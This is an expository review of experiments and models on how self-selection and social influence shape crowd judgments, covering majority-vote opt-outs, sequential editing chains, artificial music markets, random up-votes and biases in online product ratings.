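Bennett's participants earned a dollar whatever they answered, so those who knew the answers had no reason to withhold them. Kuroda, Takahashi and Kameda (2023) gave their participants such a reason in *Majority rule can help solve difficult tasks*. They showed 63 students a rapid series of 30 tilted, striped patches and asked whether the average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise. The task had four levels of difficulty and was harder when the tilts varied more.

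After each judgment, students could add it to a majority vote or rely on it alone. Those who joined the vote could earn 500 yen if the majority was right, while those who opted out could earn between 500 and 1,400 yen if their own judgment was right. The researchers then used the students' choices to simulate thousands of groups of 25.

People were more likely to leave the vote if they were more confident, meaning that they overrated their own accuracy by more, as estimated from separate bets. More skilled people and those more willing to take risks also seemed more likely to leave, but these effects were too uncertain to establish. People left most often when the task was easy and going alone paid well.

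When all 25 had to vote, the majority was right in 100, 100, 99.7 and 82.4 per cent of cases, from the easiest level to the hardest. At the easiest level, the majority of those who chose to stay was less accurate than the majority of all 25, and also less accurate than the loners whenever going alone paid more than voting. As the task got harder, the remaining voters' majority came closer to the full group's accuracy and could be more accurate than the loners.

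Kuroda and colleagues also simulated votes among equally small groups picked at random. On the easy levels, these groups were about as accurate as all 25 people, so accuracy had fallen because of who left the vote rather than because the groups were small. On the hard levels, even confident and skilled students often preferred the safety of the vote, so the crowd stayed large and competent. The simulations reuse the choices of only 63 people, who never learned during the experiment whether leaving had been the better choice. With that feedback, overconfident students might have returned to the vote.

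### Passing on the latest version

In sequential collaboration, people decide whether to contribute after seeing what is already there. Maren Mayer and Daniel Heck published three experiments on this in 2022, which are reprinted in Mayer's *Expertise-Weighing of Judgments in Wisdom of Crowds* (2022). The first person in each chain answered alone. Each later person saw only the latest answer and could keep or replace it, without knowing their place in the chain or how often others had changed the answer.

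The last version in a chain is the crowd estimate, so no arithmetic is needed. Mayer and Heck compared this estimate with the mean of the same number of independent answers. In the first experiment, 303 German students answered 65 hard questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, either independently or in chains of four. In the second, 646 adults answered the same questions, with chains of six. In the third, 333 adults placed 57 European cities on maps that showed only land, sea and borders, with chains of four.

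Answers became more accurate along the chain in all three experiments. The table compares the average error of the last version with that of independent answers. Error is measured in standard deviations of the independent answers for the general knowledge questions, and in pixels (each a little over 2 km) for the maps.

| Experiment | Last version in the chain | Mean of independent answers | Median of independent answers |
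|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, chains of four | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| General knowledge, chains of six | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Cities on maps, chains of four | 46.2 | 53.7 | 48.0 |

In the first experiment in *Comparing different types of collaboration, general knowledge items* (Mayer and Heck, 2020), chains were slightly less accurate than the mean, though chance could explain the difference. Before running the second, Mayer and Heck publicly registered the prediction that chains would be more accurate than independent crowds. The chains were slightly more accurate than the mean in that experiment, and about 16 km per city more accurate in the third.

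Even on the maps, where the chains had an advantage, most of their lead disappears when they are compared with the median of independent answers. If we measure squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, the median beats the chains. Mayer's overall conclusion that the two methods are about equally accurate fits the data better than the original prediction does.

The comparison is harder to interpret because of how Mayer and Heck handled extreme answers. One participant put the average distance to the Moon at 120 quadrillion kilometres, when the correct answer is 384,400. Mayer and Heck removed the most extreme 1 per cent of answers, and if a chain contained one of these, they dropped the whole chain for that question. Little can therefore be learned from the results about how well chains recover from an absurd answer, although correcting such answers is part of what editors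 do.

### Why the chains hold up

When people vote in turn, each follower adds to a visible tally, but in these chains later people cannot see how many others kept an answer. An early mistake therefore does not seem more credible as more people accept it, and anyone who knows better can replace it in a single step.

The option to leave an answer alone also shifts influence to whoever wrote the current version, because a person who keeps that answer gives up the chance to affect the estimate. If people who know little keep answers more often, people who know more have greater weight in the result, and nobody has to identify the experts beforehand.

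Mayer, Broß and Heck (2023), in *Expertise determines frequency and accuracy of contributions in sequential collaboration*, tested whether people behave this way. They first measured the knowledge of 281 participants by having them place 17 cities on maps. They then showed the participants 40 more cities, each marked at a location supposedly chosen by an earlier participant. The researchers had actually placed these markers 0, 40, 80 or 120 pixels from the correct location. More knowledgeable participants moved the markers more often and improved the locations more, especially when the markers were far off.

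Knowledge of geography may be correlated with other traits, so the second experiment used random assignment to create experts. Participants estimated the number of dots in a picture. Some first learned to divide the picture into nine equal areas, count the dots in one and multiply by nine, while the others read an essay about the importance of accuracy. The trained participants changed the displayed estimates more often and improved them more.

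Mayer and colleagues predicted that experts would recognise correct answers and leave them alone, but in both experiments the experts changed correct answers more often than novices did.

A third experiment used chains of two people, some trained (experts) and some not (novices). The final estimates were more accurate when the chain contained more experts and when the expert in a mixed pair came second. Experts changed novices' estimates more often than those of other experts. Novices changed both about equally often and tended to make experts' estimates worse.

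These experiments show that experts have more influence in a chain, but not how much of a chain's accuracy depends on the option to keep an answer. Mayer tried to find out by comparing chains and independent answers, each with and without the option to abstain. In the first attempt, people who could decline to give an independent answer hardly ever did, which left little to compare. The second attempt used harder questions, and accuracy did not differ between any of the four conditions.

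### Knowing who wrote the last version

Participants in these chains knew nothing about the previous contributor. On many websites, people can see a contributor's name or profile, which could lead them to defer to some contributors and overrule others. *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* (2025) reports five experiments on whether this happens. The first three, with 85, 186 and 302 people, showed participants the previous contributor's expertise, gender and group membership respectively. None of these had a significant effect on how often people changed an answer or by how much.

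Two larger experiments tested the effect of expertise again. The first, with 538 people, found no effect, and the second, with 878, found an effect too small for the researchers to consider important. Mayer and Kimmerle conclude in *Minimizing Social Biases in Group Judgments with Sequential Collaboration* that sequential collaboration seems to minimise social bias.

That conclusion goes further than the results. The experiments measured how people reacted to labels only within sequential collaboration, so they cannot show that another procedure would have produced more bias. Ignoring labels also has a drawback. A novice who knows that an expert wrote the current answer has a good reason to leave it alone, but these participants made almost no use of that information.

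### A model of one edit

Mayer and Heck (2025), in *Modeling dependent group judgments*, turn this account into a mathematical model. Each person has a range of values that seem plausible, which follows a bell curve around the truth. Its standard deviation is D × E, where D is the difficulty of the question and E runs from near 0 for an expert to near 1 for a novice. The further the current answer lies from the middle of this curve, the more likely the person is to change it:

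chance of changing = g + (1 − g) × 4 × [Φ(z) − ½]²

Here g is the person's general tendency to change things, z is the current answer's distance from the truth divided by D × E, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. People who change the answer draw a new one from a narrower bell curve, centred on

truth + E × (current answer − truth)

The second term represents *anchoring*, the pull of a number that someone has just seen. It affects novices more than experts.

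Suppose the truth is 300 m, the current answer is 360 m, D is 100 m and g is 0.25. An expert with E = 0.2 will almost certainly change the answer, and the replacement will be centred on 312 m. A novice with E = 0.8 will change it 47 per cent of the time, and the replacement will be centred on 348 m. Once an expert has changed the answer to 312 m, the chance that the next person changes it is 40 per cent for an expert and 26 per cent for a novice.

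The model therefore reproduces the result Mayer and colleagues had not expected. An expert's plausible range is so narrow that even a nearly correct answer can look wrong. The example also shows why experts help more late in a chain. If the novice's new answers have a standard deviation of 32 m, 0.4 times the original, a novice who replaces 312 m will typically end up about 33 m from the truth. An expert who replaces it will typically end up about 8 m away.

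### Where chains stop improving or fail

Mayer and Heck built the model to fit the earlier experiments, so its agreement with them is weak evidence for it. They then used it to predict results in longer chains and tested the predictions on 703 people, who placed cities on maps in chains of 20. After six people, the chains were about 12 pixels, or 26 km, more accurate than averages of the same number of independent answers. After 20, their advantage was only about 6 pixels, which chance could explain.

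Long chains lose their advantage because their errors do not cancel as they would in a mean of independent, unbiased answers. The final version is still one person's answer, and any edit along the way may make it worse. In preliminary results from chains of 20, Mayer found that people changed answers about as often late in the chain as early on. The size of the changes fell over the first three steps, then levelled off at around 50 pixels, or more than 100 km.

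The model predicts that averages become more accurate than chains in large groups if guesses scatter evenly around the truth. This did not happen in groups of up to 20 people. The results looked more like a version of the model with lopsided guesses, in which the mean settles on a wrong value as the group grows. Guesses on the maps are lopsided, since people tend to place cities near coasts and borders too close to the middle of the country.

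The model also predicts when chains will do badly. If everyone knows about the same amount, the choice between keeping and changing an answer no longer gives anyone useful extra weight. If people anchor strongly on the current answer but still make wild guesses, errors persist.

A shared bias is more damaging. If everyone's plausible range is centred too high, the right answer looks too low and people raise it. When Mayer and Heck shifted the centre by up to a fifth of a standard deviation, with the largest shift for novices, chains became less accurate than the mean of independent answers, and larger shifts widened the gap. When lopsided guesses produced a similar shift instead, chains remained more accurate. Mayer and Heck expect real biases to combine the two, so the model alone cannot show which method is safer on a given question.

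Every form of choice in this section depends on confidence being a reasonable guide to accuracy. Bennett warns that a crowd that chooses its questions may do worse than one that does not on questions where the more confident people are more often wrong. Suppose 30 out of 100 people know the answer to a two-choice question, 50 are sure of the wrong answer and 20 would guess. If everyone answers, about 40 per cent of the answers are correct. If the guessers abstain, the figure falls to 37.5 per cent.

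Confident people who are wrong can do more damage in a chain than in an average, because they replace a correct answer. Mayer points out that people with little expertise may overestimate it and make edits they should have left to others. Each person has a sixth of the weight in an average of six answers, but the last person to edit in a chain of six can decide the whole estimate. A correct answer that has been replaced survives only if someone has kept the earlier versions, as Wikipedia does in its page histories.

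## Field experiments on live websites

Researchers can run controlled experiments on live websites by randomly changing what some users see as they rate, fund and download things for their own reasons. Without random assignment, it is hard to separate influence from merit. A comment with many up-votes may attract more because readers copy each other or because it is a good comment. If researchers add an up-vote to randomly chosen comments, those comments are on average no better than the rest, so any later difference in their scores must come from the added vote.

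There is no correct answer to how good a song or a petition is, so researchers often compare the crowd's judgment with that of a similar group who saw nobody else's choices. The comparison shows how much social influence changed the crowd's judgment, but not whether either group was right.

### Eight copies of a music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them free. Most participants came from a website for teenagers and young adults. Participants chose which songs to try and how many.

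The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They split the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. These visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting from zero. The separate worlds let the researchers compare several outcomes for the same song, whereas only one can be observed outside an experiment.

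The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. The second time, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded songs at the top in the eight worlds.

The researchers defined a song's success as its share of all downloads in its world. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share and approaches 1 if one song has nearly all the downloads. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. If a song had 10 per cent of downloads in one world and 4 per cent in another, the difference would be six percentage points.

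Some of this difference is chance, because the average song in the grid experiment had only about 17 downloads per world. For a baseline, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group in half at random and compared the halves. A song's success varied more between the worlds with visible counts than between these halves. Success was also more unequal among songs in all eight of these worlds in each experiment than in the independent group. Both effects were larger when the songs were ranked by downloads.

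That last comparison is weaker than the others, because visitors were not randomly assigned to the grid or the ranked list. Women made up 36 per cent of participants in the first experiment and 74 per cent in the second. Ranking also changes which songs people notice. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, reanalysed the data and found that a song's place in the list affected people's choices even in the independent group, where the order was random. Some of the apparent herding in the ranked worlds may therefore have come from people clicking on songs in prominent positions.

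### How far quality limited success

Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its popularity in the independent group, so this measure reflects the tastes of these particular visitors. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. In a 2007 article for *The New York Times*, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

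This measure of quality is rough. Half the visitors played no more than one song, and in the grid experiment the average song had about 33 downloads from the independent group. Chance alone would typically move such a count by about six. The measure may therefore be wrong for some songs that seem to have done better or worse than they deserved.

A later reanalysis suggests that the visible counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A good song with few downloads was therefore held back mainly because few people had tried it, and it could recover if enough people did.

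Songs did show signs of recovering. Hashemi and colleagues compared new downloads in the first and second halves of each world's history. The rank correlation between popularity and quality rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the grid experiment and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the ranked one, with increases in 15 of the 16 worlds. But when songs were ranked by downloads, the choices of the first 30 visitors still predicted later popularity better than quality did.

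Salganik and colleagues found that inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable by the end of the experiment, and concluded that more visitors would probably not have changed the results much. That stability is compatible with a gradual recovery, because their measures used running totals that included all the early downloads.

### Turning the chart upside down

In 2008, Salganik and Watts published a harsher test with 12,207 participants. They let a ranking form from real downloads, then inverted it for some later visitors. They swapped the download counts of the most and least popular songs, then those of the second and second-last, and so on. After that, new downloads were added to the swapped counts as usual.

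For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall, so the false chart harmed the audience as well as the bands.

Van de Rijt reanalyzed the music experiments and found that the mismatch between quality and popularity had mostly disappeared by the end of the trials and still seemed to be shrinking. As in the urn experiments, an undeserved lead attracted extra choices, but too few to maintain the lead.

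### One random vote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) tested a much smaller intervention on a site where users vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, they could not name the site for legal reasons, but Aral compared it to Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. About 4,000 received a random up-vote as soon as they appeared, about 1,900 received a random down-vote, and the rest served as controls.

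The random up-vote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up and raised final scores by 25 per cent on average. A random down-vote had no such lasting effect, because some people followed it while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). The effect of up-votes also varied with the topic and with whether people were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies.

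Users may not correct unfair down-votes on every site. When other researchers later cast random votes on Reddit, down-votes lowered the average final scores of both posts and comments.

A comment's score can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a comment would normally get seven up-votes and three down-votes, for a score of 4. If an early vote draws attention to it and twice as many people vote in the same proportions, the score rises to 8. Users of this site tended to vote up, so extra turnout would raise scores by itself. An early up-vote might also attract a different kind of voter, such as people who like nearly everything.

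The researchers could examine these explanations because they observed the same users voting on many comments. Both kinds of random vote increased turnout, but Taylor reports little evidence that they attracted different types of voters. Within groups of similar users, however, the proportion of up-votes changed when a comment had received a random vote. He concludes that changed opinions were a significant part of the effect. In the music market, by contrast, the counts seem to have affected which songs people tried more than what they thought of them.

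### Whether an early advantage lasts

In 2014, van de Rijt and three co-authors gave early boosts at random on four websites. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes the results. The table shows the average support from other users on three of the sites, not counting the boost.

| Site | Random boost | Later support without boost | Later support with boost |
|---|---|---|---|
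| Kickstarter (200 new projects) | A donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions (305 new reviews) | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Change.org (200 new petitions) | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

The fourth site was Wikipedia, where the researchers gave awards to some of its most productive editors. A month later, these editors had received noticeably more awards from colleagues than similar editors who got no award from the researchers. The gaps lasted until the end of the observation period on all four sites, though chance could explain the gap for petitions.

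Larger boosts added little. In a further test on Kickstarter, 32 per cent of projects with no boost attracted a donation from someone else, compared with 74 per cent of those that started with one donor and 87 per cent of those that started with four. The difference between one and four donors was not statistically significant.

One random donation led to about 1.4 more, but the advantage did not grow indefinitely because most of the benefit seems to come from no longer having zero donors, which can happen only once per project. If each later donation had also led to 1.4 more, donations would have kept multiplying.

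van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, returned to the uncertain result for petitions. They posted 400 petitions of their own on Change.org, all about economic inequality, and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it. None of these numbers was high enough to put a petition on the site's list of popular ones, so the extra signatures could work only by impressing people who had already found the petition.

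Most of the later signatures came from people who signed several of the petitions, including one who signed 321. Excluding these repeat signers, the average number of new signatures rose from 0.47 for petitions that started with 5 signatures to 0.81 for those that started with 59. The effect was statistically significant but tiny, about one extra signature for every 150 a petition started with. With repeat signers included, it was not significant.

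Van de Rijt and colleagues point out that the influence of friends, or a place on a list that more people see, could have a much stronger effect. Display may matter in cultural markets too. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues argue in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, based on their own experiment, that social influence does not have to make such markets unpredictable.

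### Later versions of the music market

*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) repeated the music experiment with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, and again found that social influence produced an unpredictable market dominated by a few winners. Social influence also led some groups to develop local tastes that differed from the prevailing taste.

Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, let people change the products as well as choose between them. They paid 1,008 online participants to edit small black-and-white images in 128 separate markets, and asked each to make an image that later participants would pick. Each person looked at up to 12 recent images, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the market. In half the markets, participants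 could see how often earlier participants had picked each image.

Visible popularity raised the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69. It also made the images in a market more alike, and people made smaller changes to the ones they picked.

To measure quality independently of the markets, the researchers had a separate group of 486 people rate the images. For the first 48 of the 60 rounds, the raters found images from markets with visible popularity less attractive and less creative. In the last 12 rounds, this gap shrank or reversed, though the reversal could be due to chance. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that bold changes help while the images are poor but are more likely to spoil good ones.

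In 2026, Hashemi and colleagues ran a version of the 2006 experiment with language models in place of people. The models generally herded more than the human participants had and corrected themselves less reliably.

### Popularity and accuracy

In these experiments, everyone in a world or on a site sees the same early votes, which push many people's choices in the same direction. Their errors are therefore correlated, and a larger crowd does not average out the shared error. A real site has only one history, but if it could run eight copies of itself, averaging their charts would remove much of the error, because each copy would favour different songs by chance.

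Popularity therefore separates the very good from the very bad better than it ranks the many items in between. It may also be unreliable at the very top. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) discusses models in which early luck attracts further success so strongly that the most successful are not the best, and cites an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US *Billboard* charts. Acts with a top-20 hit on average reached no higher than 40th to 45th place with their next single, while acts that had reached 22nd to 30th place had the best prospects. This evidence is only suggestive, because the analysis uses a later chart position to judge an earlier one and early luck was not assigned at random.

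For questions of fact, even the estimate of a group of people answering independently is an imperfect standard of accuracy, as the question about Helen of Troy's husband showed. An experiment on a live site can show that a random vote moved the crowd's verdict by 25 per cent, but checking whether the crowd became less accurate requires a correct answer from another source.

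## What millions of online ratings show about self-selected raters

Self-selection affects the average on an ordinary rating site in three ways. Only some people buy a product, only some buyers rate it, and the current average affects who buys next. These kinds of selection can push the average in opposite directions.

### Who buys and who bothers to rate

Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected more than four million Amazon reviews of about 80,000 books, DVDs and videos. In each category, between 72 and 78 per cent of reviews gave four or five stars. The typical distribution was *J-shaped*, with many five-star ratings, a smaller number of one-star ratings and few in between. Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive* describes a later study of hundreds of millions of reviews, in which many were also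 extreme and most were positive.

One possible explanation is that people really love or hate most products. To test this, Hu and his co-authors gave a randomly chosen music CD to 66 students and asked all of them to rate it. Of the 60 who did, 3 per cent gave it five stars and 7 per cent gave it one. On Amazon, almost half the reviewers of the same CD gave it five stars and 17 per cent gave it one. The students' mean rating was 3.12, compared with 3.54 on Amazon.

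Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to two kinds of self-selection. People who expect to like a product are more likely to buy it, which raises the average. Buyers with strong opinions are also more likely to write a review, so moderate opinions are underrepresented. The second effect can raise or lower the average. Suppose that if all 100 buyers of a product rated it, 4 would give it one star, 12 two, 28 three, 36 four and 20 five, for a mean of 3.56. If everyone who would give one or five stars posts a review but only a quarter of the others do, the site shows 4, 3, 7, 9 and 20 ratings, and the mean rises to 3.88.

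The comparison with the students cannot separate the two effects, because the students chose neither the CD nor whether to rate it. It also covers only one CD, and students may have different tastes from Amazon's customers. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) note in *Learning from Online Ratings* that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one.

### Asking more people for ratings

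A site can ask customers who haven't left a review to write one. Steam, a large online store for computer games, began doing this in October 2019. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, infer that the request appeared after about three hours of play. They used 21.6 million reviews of 315 games to compare players just above and just below that threshold, before and after the change. Once the requests began, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above the threshold as just below it. The jump in the share of positive reviews at the threshold was also 6.6 percentage points larger than before.

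Asking players to rate games therefore seems to have raised Steam's ratings, whereas the students whom Hu and colleagues asked to rate a CD gave it lower ratings than Amazon's reviewers did. This is probably because the students had not chosen the CD, while someone who has played a game for three hours chose to buy it and kept playing. A request can bring in ratings from customers who would not otherwise leave them, but not from people who never bought the game or who quit after an hour.

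The extra reviews also made declines harder to see. Chen and colleagues identified months in which reviews from the first two hours of play got worse, and checked whether a label with fixed boundaries, like Steam's own, would have changed. The share of these downturns that changed the label fell from 42 to 12 per cent just above the threshold, and went from 41 to 47 per cent just below it.

Much of this comes from the scale. If complaints double relative to praise, a game with 70 per cent positive reviews falls to 54 per cent, but one with 95 per cent falls only to 90. When Chen and colleagues measured how well the reviews themselves distinguished bad months from ordinary ones, the larger number of reviews made up for most of the loss, and chance could explain the rest. They recommend that sites that ask for reviews change the cutoffs for their labels.

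### Early buyers and falling averages

The people who buy a product first often differ from those who buy it later. *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* (Li and Hitt, 2007) models customers who know before buying how much they like some features of a product, such as a book's author, and discover the rest afterward. If customers who like the known features also tend to like the rest, the first buyers are fans and their ratings are higher than those of the wider public.

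Li and Hitt tested this with Amazon reviews of 2,203 hardback books. The running average fell over time for 71 per cent of the books, rose for 18 per cent and showed no clear trend for the rest. Their fitted curve for the whole sample is approximately

average rating = 3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156t)

where t is the number of weeks since publication. The average starts at 4.31 and loses half of its excess over 3.89 about every four and a half weeks. Averages were more likely to fall for authors who had published more books before, and who therefore probably had more fans.

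For 427 books, the average rating fell below its long-run level before recovering. It was typically about 0.16 stars too low between the sixth and nineteenth weeks. In the model, this happens only if readers take the fans' praise at face value. Some then buy a book that doesn't suit them, and their low ratings bring the average down. With more than 2,000 tests, some of these dips were probably due to chance, but they were more common for books that divided readers and books by prolific authors, as the model predicts.

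Fake reviews could also make early averages too high. Li and Hitt dropped the first five reviews of each book and got almost the same curve. But dropping five may not be enough, because *The Logic of Collective Rating*, which examines 452 Amazon products with more than 50 ratings each, suggests that some of the first ten ratings may be fake. In that sample, the average first rating was 4.35, the average 61st 3.89, and the average 277th 4.44. The later rise is partly due to a change in which products were averaged, since only about a tenth of them received 277 ratings, and products with more ratings tended to have higher averages.

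### When the average decides who comes next

In *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2018) found this link on a much larger scale. In more than 80 million online ratings, items with high averages tended to attract more additional ratings than items with low averages. They used computer simulations to show that when an item's average affects how many more people rate it, averages end up too low.

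For example, suppose an item's true quality is 3, and each rater gives it a 2 or a 4 with equal probability. A second person rates it only if the first gave it a 4.

| Ratings | Probability | Average shown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4, then 2 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 4, then 4 | 1/4 | 4 |

The expected average is 2.75. A first rating that is too high attracts a second person, whose rating will tend to lower the average, but nobody comes to correct a first rating that is too low.

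No rater in this example is biased. The pooled ratings of many such items have a mean of 3, because items with two ratings count twice. Meng's formula would therefore show no systematic error in the pooled ratings. The bias appears when a site averages each item's ratings separately and people compare those averages.

More generally, if a second rater comes with probability *a* after a 4 and *b* after a 2, then

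expected average = 3 − (*a* − *b*)/4

The bias depends on the difference between the two probabilities. If only one person in a hundred leaves a second rating, but a low first rating doesn't make people less likely to leave one, there is no bias.

Items with few ratings are underrated the most. In the example, every item with one rating has an average of 2 and every item with two ratings has an average of 3 or 4, although all are equally good. Le Mens and colleagues found the same kind of error in simulations, where items with few ratings ranked lower by average rating than by quality. They also found the predicted pattern of biases in an experiment and in large sets of online ratings.

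The bias fades if people keep rating low-scoring items, even slowly, but it can last if a site makes those items hard to find. Steam tells developers that it is less likely to feature a game whose score falls below 40 per cent, according to Chen and colleagues. Showing the newest reviews first can have a similar effect, since a bad review at the top discourages the buyers whose reviews would replace it. *Social Learning with Limited Attention* (2024) finds that negative reviews persist as a result. In its simulations, the seller loses more revenue from this persistence than it gains from the generous ratings of self-selected fans.

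### Early praise can have the opposite effect

When raters follow early praise, by contrast, averages end up too high. In the experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, random up-votes inflated comments' scores in this way.

We can add herding to the example. Suppose that after seeing a 4, the second rater's average rating is 3 + *h* instead of 3, while a 2 has no such influence. The expected average becomes

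3 − (*a* − *b*)/4 + *ah*/4

The average is too high if *h* is greater than 1 − *b*/*a*. If people are 60 per cent as likely to rate an item after a 2 as after a 4, herding outweighs the other bias once it adds more than 0.4 stars to the second rating. If almost no one rates an item after a 2, herding would have to add almost a full star.

Average ratings are therefore likely to be too low when people use them to choose among many restaurants or films and then rate their own experience. They are likely to be too high when people come across items regardless of the score and can rate them quickly while seeing it. Comments on a discussion site fit the second case, since even random down-votes did not drive voters away.

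Herding can also make averages too low. Di Lizia studied a change in the information that reviewers of games could see. Before the change, a 10 per cent higher average rating made a positive review 5.4 per cent more likely. Afterwards, the increase was only 2.8 per cent. Games benefited overall, mostly because the worse-rated ones received more positive reviews, which suggests that reviewers had been adding to earlier criticism. Where low scores also discourage buyers, both effects would pull the average down.

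Some people react against the crowd. On the film site Flixster, users sometimes followed strangers' ratings and sometimes went against them, depending on how popular the film was, but consistently followed their friends' ratings (Lee, Hosanagar and Tan, 2015, *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd?*). The marketing journal GfK MIR (2013) describes research in which occasional raters were more positive than frequent raters and tended to follow others, while frequent raters tended to set themselves apart.

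### Mistakes that leave no evidence

Only people who have bought a product can report their experience of it, so ratings can end a cascade of mistaken purchases but not one in which everyone mistakenly avoids a good product. A theory Yoon published in 2015 implies that ratings can even do harm when a product is good, because bad ratings from a few unlucky early buyers may stop everyone else from trying it.

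In *Information Cascades with Informative Ratings*, Conlon, Healy and Yoon (2016) tested this with students in groups of eight or nine, who chose in turn whether to buy a product or pass. Each student had a private signal about the product that was right with probability 5/9. Buyers gained $2 if the product was good and lost $2 if it was bad, plus or minus a random amount representing a lucky or unlucky experience. Passing paid nothing. In some sessions, every buyer had to leave a truthful rating, which matched the product's real quality with probability 4/7.

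With ratings, the average buying cascade shortened from 3.2 choices to 2.2, as the theory predicts. But the researchers' estimates suggest this happened largely because ratings made the students less eager to buy in general. When the product was good, ratings did not noticeably increase the share of cascades in which people wrongly declined to buy it.

The experiment was a weak test of that second prediction because the students bought far too often, even when the evidence was against buying. Without ratings, buying cascades were nearly four times as common as passing cascades, although theory predicts equal numbers. After several people in a row passed, someone usually bought soon and, in the sessions with ratings, supplied new evidence. Real customers may be less willing to buy when a mistake costs more than a couple of dollars.

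### What careful readers could learn

In that experiment, people's experiences of the same product differed only by luck. In *Learning from Reviews*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) let tastes differ too, so enthusiasts may still buy after bad reviews. Their purchases keep new reviews coming but also change whose opinions the reviews express.

Suppose half of a film's potential audience are fans of the genre. If the film is good, 90 per cent of fans and 60 per cent of the others will like it. If it is bad, the figures are 60 and 20 per cent. When everyone watches, a good film gets 75 per cent likes and a bad one gets 40. When a poor reputation keeps everyone but the fans away, a bad film gets 60 per cent, which is closer to the good film's 75 than to the 40 it would get if everyone watched.

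Acemoglu and colleagues prove that customers can correct for self-selection if they see the full history and reason perfectly. They can work out what earlier customers believed at each point, and so which kinds of people would have bought. Under mild assumptions, their beliefs converge on the product's true quality. Customers who see only a summary, such as the share of likes, can also learn the true quality, but under more restrictive assumptions.

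Learning is exponentially fast in both cases. Its speed depends on how differently people review good and bad products, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. A more finely graded rating system always speeds up learning. Showing the full history instead of a summary does not always do so, because it also changes who buys.

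Few shoppers are likely to reason this way, and the dips that Li and Hitt found suggest that many don't. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Besbes and Scarsini in which customers just average earlier reviews and overestimate quality, though simple rules of thumb can correct the error.

It can also help to record people's judgments before they see anyone else's. *Who Enters the Record?* (2026) models an archive that people pay to read, and those who pay are less sure of their own judgment. The archive still converges on the truth if it stores the choice each buyer made before reading it. The chance that it points to the wrong answer after *n* entries is at most e^(−2n(q − ½)²), where *q* is the lowest accuracy of any entry. With *q* = 0.6 and 200 entries, that is less than 2 per cent. Under the paper's other recording rule, the same self-selection eventually stops buyers' actions from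 correcting the record.

### A rating market with known answers

Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Stars*, built an online market to test whether ratings led people to the right product. Participants could take a safe payment or choose one of two celebrity quizzes, which paid according to their score. In one version of the market, one quiz was easier for everybody. In the other, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other suited people over 50. With ratings switched on, the researchers ran 14 sequences for each version, each with 30 people, half young and half old, in random order. Each person saw the average rating and the number of ratings so far for both quizzes.

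Ratings raised earnings when one quiz was easier for everyone, but made no difference when the best choice depended on age. In the second case, the preferences of whoever happened to arrive first influenced later arrivals, so different sequences of people favoured different quizzes.

Of the people who took a quiz, 97 per cent rated it, probably because the request appeared immediately and took little effort. Missing ratings therefore cannot explain the failure. When two groups have opposite tastes, their combined average does not help either group choose, even if everyone rates honestly.

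Bohren and colleagues tried three remedies in the market where tastes differed. Showing separate ratings for the young and the old raised earnings. Hiding a quiz's ratings until it had five made the sequences depend less on who came first, but did not raise average earnings. Personal recommendations from an algorithm raised earnings about as much as separate ratings did, although people who took the quiz that suited them earned less than with separate ratings. The researchers attribute this to self-selection in the algorithm's training data, which came only from people who had chosen to take a quiz.

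### What records alone cannot settle

On a live site, good items may attract more ratings because they are good. This would produce the pattern that Le Mens and colleagues found in the 80 million ratings, but it would not bias the averages. The bias arises only when people respond to the part of an average that is due to chance, as when an unluckily low first rating puts off the next customer. Their experiment supports this mechanism, but measuring how large its effect is on a particular site would require randomly changing the averages that people see.

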